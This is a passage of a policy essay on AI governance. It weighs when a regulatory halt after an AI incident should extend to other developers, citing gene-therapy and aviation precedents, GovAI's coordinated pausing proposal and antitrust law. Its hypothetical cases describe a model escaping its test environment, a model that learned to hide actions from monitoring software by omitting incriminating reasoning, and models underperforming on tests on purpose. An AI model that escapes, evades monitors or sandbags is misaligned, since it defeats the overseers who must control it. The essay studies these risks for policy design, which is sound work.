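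These faults lay in how one institute ran its trials, so it made sense to stop that institute's work with patients and leave other hospitals alone. But the viral vector had also played a part, and researchers elsewhere were using similar viruses. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of this research, asked those researchers for their safety records instead of stopping them. Poor reporting, which had looked like one institute's failing, turned out to be common. The replies listed 691 serious adverse events, and researchers had reported only 39 of them as promptly as the rules required.

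The FDA acted more broadly in 2003. A French team had used a different vector, a retrovirus, to treat boys born without a working immune system. The treatment worked, but in 2002 one of the boys developed a leukemia-like disease, and the FDA stopped the few American trials that most resembled the French one. When a second boy fell ill, the agency halted about 27 trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, although it knew of no such illness among their patients. The likely cause was the vector, which had inserted its gene next to one that can cause cancer. Trials that used other vectors continued.

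### One type of aircraft, or all of them

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Software new to that model had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The problem looked partly specific to Lion Air, which had fitted a badly calibrated sensor and kept the plane in service after trouble on its previous flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

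In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so. American airlines had to stop flying the MAX even though none of them had crashed one. They could keep flying older 737s, which did not have the software.

On September 11, 2001, the FAA closed American airspace to all civilian flights, which forced about 4,500 aircraft to land. Hijackers had taken over four airliners, and officials did not know how many more hijackers were in the air. Grounding one airline or one model would have been pointless because a hijacker could board any plane.

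| Halt | Where the cause lay | Who had to stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania trials, 2000 | Mainly in one institute's conduct | All the institute's trials | The university ended the institute's human trials in May 2000 |
| Retrovirus trials, 2003 | In a shared vector | About 27 trials | About three months before the FDA began to let trials resume |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | In shared software | Every American airline that flew the model | 20 months |
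| US airspace, 2001 | In a threat to any flight | All civilian flights | Two days for airlines, which then resumed under stricter security |

### The shared-cause test

To apply the shared-cause test to AI, officials would identify what caused an incident and which other developers have the same cause. A misconfigured test environment may exist at only one company, a flawed training method at three, and a dangerous capability at every company whose models are good enough. The May 2010 drilling moratorium failed in court largely because officials had not shown this kind of link between BP's well and the 33 others they stopped.

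Officials often do not know the cause of an incident at first. In 2003 and in 2019, regulators acted broadly only after a second case. A second case is strong evidence of a shared cause because two similar failures are unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose officials put the chance that a fault is shared at 20 percent. Suppose also that another developer has a 30 percent chance of a similar incident within a month if the fault is shared, and a 1 percent chance if it is not. A second incident within that month would then raise the probability of a shared fault from 20 to about 88 percent.

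Waiting for that evidence can lead to great harm, as the second 737 MAX crash showed. In the same example, the chance of another incident during the month is 6.8 percent. If that incident would do $100 billion in damage, a month's halt that reliably prevented it would be worth up to $6.8 billion, even though the fault is probably local. The figures are invented, but they show why officials may reasonably stop other developers briefly before they can prove the cause is shared.

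### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023 by the AI governance research center GovAI, Alaga and Schuett propose a halt that spreads automatically. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The other developers, once notified, stop work on their own similar models. All of them also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can use it to catch up.

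During the pause, the first developer isolates its model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an outside auditor's help. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that set off the pause. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what makes the other developers stop.

| Version | What makes other developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
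|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, but they think the law should eventually require pausing. They also expect the scheme to give developers a reason to share safety research, because each would suffer if a rival's model failed.

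The scheme assumes that similar models will develop similar capabilities. This is often reasonable, since leading developers use much the same methods. But the scheme does not specify how similar two models must be. It lists design, size, training data and computing power as possible comparisons and leaves the choice to later research. It would also work badly for a local fault, because a capability test cannot show whether a rival has left its own test environment open.

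Companies could also use the scheme against each other. A developer that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and a leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold its competitors back. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and whistleblower protections, which would probably catch a faked failure more easily than a test that someone had made too strict.

### Why antitrust law may forbid an agreement

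The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell new products, so a court might never consider its benefits.

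A developer that pauses on its own under public pressure runs little antitrust risk, because it hasn't agreed to anything. A contract among all the developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Inspections, notices and penalties would make companies keep their promise to pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made one.

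Safety might not be an accepted defense even if a court did weigh the benefits. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could answer that they risk causing a catastrophe for people who never bought their products, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years testing that argument in court, when losing would mean paying three times the damages.

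If a statute required companies to pause when a model crossed a threshold, most of the problem would disappear, because companies that pause to obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. The same reasoning supports writing the rule for spreading a halt into an emergency law rather than leaving it to the companies.

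### Have the companies received permission?

As far as the public record showed in late November 2026, no developer had received an antitrust exemption for a coordinated pause. Developers also had no general guidance from the government. Just Security reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The agencies began considering a replacement in February 2026 and accepted comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

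Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He offered to meet any frontier developer and said he was considering updating federal guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this 2014 guidance covers technical details such as the signs of an attack. It does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

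OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that several developers also agreed at the White House on September 29 to meet regularly and set safety standards. The agreement is voluntary and cannot change antitrust law. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7 AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed one.

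Favorable guidance would only partly protect the companies. It would show how the two federal agencies planned to use their powers, and a court might find it persuasive, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Four subscribers to AI services have already sued over an alleged agreement much looser than anything GovAI proposed.

### Five firms out of five

A rule for AI could copy the Fed's five-firm minimum and require every halt to cover at least five developers. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so every halt would then be an industry-wide pause. Officials could not stop one company from using a faulty test environment without also halting four others.

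Offering loans to more banks than necessary does little harm because a bank can decline a loan it doesn't need, whereas a developer has to comply with a halt.

The minimum exists to prevent favoritism, and the shared-cause test can prevent it without fixing a number. The test requires officials to stop every developer that has the fault, whether one or all five, and to explain why they spared the rest. An official who wanted to hurt one company would have to claim that only that company had the fault, and its rivals' records might disprove this.

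### A halt in steps

Congress could build the test into a standby law with three steps:

1. After an incident, an official orders the developer responsible to stop the dangerous activity and hand over its records.
2. Unless the cause is clearly local, every developer with a comparable model stops the same activity for up to 14 days.
3. A developer that shows it lacks the fault may resume immediately. After 14 days the others may resume too, unless the official finds in writing that a particular developer has the fault.

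For the first two weeks, therefore, each developer has to show that it is safe, after which the burden of proof shifts to the government. Fourteen days is only an example, but a short freeze is less likely to change which developer leads. In the delay model, a rival 1.6 months behind cannot overtake the first developer in two weeks, even if officials release the rival on the first day. If a longer order applied to the first developer alone, that developer might lose its lead before anyone knew whether its rivals had the same fault.

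Three incidents show how the steps would work. In each there are five developers, A to E, and the trouble begins at A.

#### A security failure at one company

A's model escapes its test environment because an engineer left an internet connection open. The official orders A to stop running such tests, and the others stop theirs too. On the second day, investigators find the open connection in A's records. B, C and D show that their tests have no such connection and resume on the fourth day. E discovers that it made the same mistake, closes the connection and resumes on the sixth day. A resumes after an inspector checks its repair.

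Nobody has to stop training or selling models. If the records had revealed the cause within hours, the official could have skipped the freeze and asked the other developers to check their systems, as the National Institutes of Health did in gene therapy. E's mistake shows why officials should ask even when a fault seems confined to one developer.

#### A flaw in a shared training method

Developer A discovers that its model has been hiding some of its actions from monitoring software. Investigators blame a training method that rewarded the model whenever its written reasoning looked harmless, which taught it to leave incriminating reasoning out of the text. B and C used the same method, but D and E did not.

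D's training records show this, and D resumes on the fifth day. E's case is harder because E trained its model partly on outputs from A's model, so E's model might have learned the same behavior. It must pass a test for hidden actions before E can resume. On the fourteenth day, the official issues findings against B and C. A, B and C may not use the affected models until they retrain them or show that the behavior is gone.

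D and E may gain customers, and perhaps the lead, while the other three repair their models. Progress at the frontier may hardly slow if either was already near it. That is acceptable here because the halt is meant to remove a fault, and a careful company that avoided the method is not held back because others used it.

#### A capability that everyone will soon reach

Developer A's new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It has not attacked anyone, and A has made no mistake. Developers B and C are three and seven weeks behind A, respectively.

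The third step fails in this case. B can honestly show on the first day that its model lacks the capability, but it will have it three weeks later, and C will have it a month after that. Assuming developers keep their usual speed, releasing them because they are not dangerous yet would delay the danger by three weeks at most.

For dangerous capabilities, the law would therefore need a different way to lift the freeze. Developers below the dangerous level could continue, but officials would test their models every two weeks and stop each developer before it reached that level. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer gains about 0.6 points between tests, so it would have to stop at least that far below the dangerous level. Within seven weeks, orders to single companies would have become a pause for A, B and C. The pause could end when the companies had safeguards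 that reliably prevented this kind of misuse.

Officials could instead pause all five developers from the start. That would be simpler and would preserve A's lead, but it would also stop D and E while their models were still harmless. The choice depends mostly on how much officials trust the tests. If a developer can make its model perform badly on purpose, or if capabilities can jump between tests, stopping everyone is safer. Neither method binds developers in other countries, so the pause can be useful only until the closest of them catches up.

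### Objections to spreading a halt

Investigators may need much longer than 14 days. American investigations of air accidents usually take more than a year. However, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX before it had a full report, relying on wreckage and satellite data that showed similarities between the two crashes. An official could likewise act on a provisional view of the cause and correct it later.

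The harder case is an incident that nobody can explain after two weeks. It could happen again if the other developers resume, but extending the freeze would penalize them because the government hasn't found the cause. Congress could allow one extension if the official explained what investigators still needed to learn and why the danger was too great to let developers resume before then.

Developers would also argue about which models are "comparable". One that wanted to stay out of the freeze could point to a small difference in design, or keep vague records of how it had trained its model. Companies that were far behind might want a narrow definition covering only the leaders. Officials could reduce these arguments by defining comparable models by the suspected fault. If they suspected the training method, a model of any size would be comparable if its developer had used that method or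 had trained it on the outputs of a model made with that method. If a developer's records did not settle the question, officials could presume that its model was comparable. Until officials had some idea of the cause, they would need a rough substitute for this definition, such as similar scores on the official tests.

The rule is hardest to justify to developers that did nothing wrong, because it makes them prove their innocence. No one can prove that a model is free of every hidden fault, so the official should have to name the suspected fault and list the evidence that would clear a developer. A small company may have few people to collect that evidence, and an official who is slow to read it could keep a harmless developer halted. The law could release a developer automatically if the official did not answer within, say, three days. The AI Kill Switch Act instead treats silence as a refusal.

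To show that it lacks a fault, a developer must also know what the fault is, but the details may reveal A's trade secrets or help an attacker. Officials could describe the fault confidentially to a few people at each company. Going through the government would also spare competitors direct discussions of their products, which can raise antitrust concerns. But some of A's methods would still reach its rivals, and a developer that expected this would have one more reason not to report an incident.
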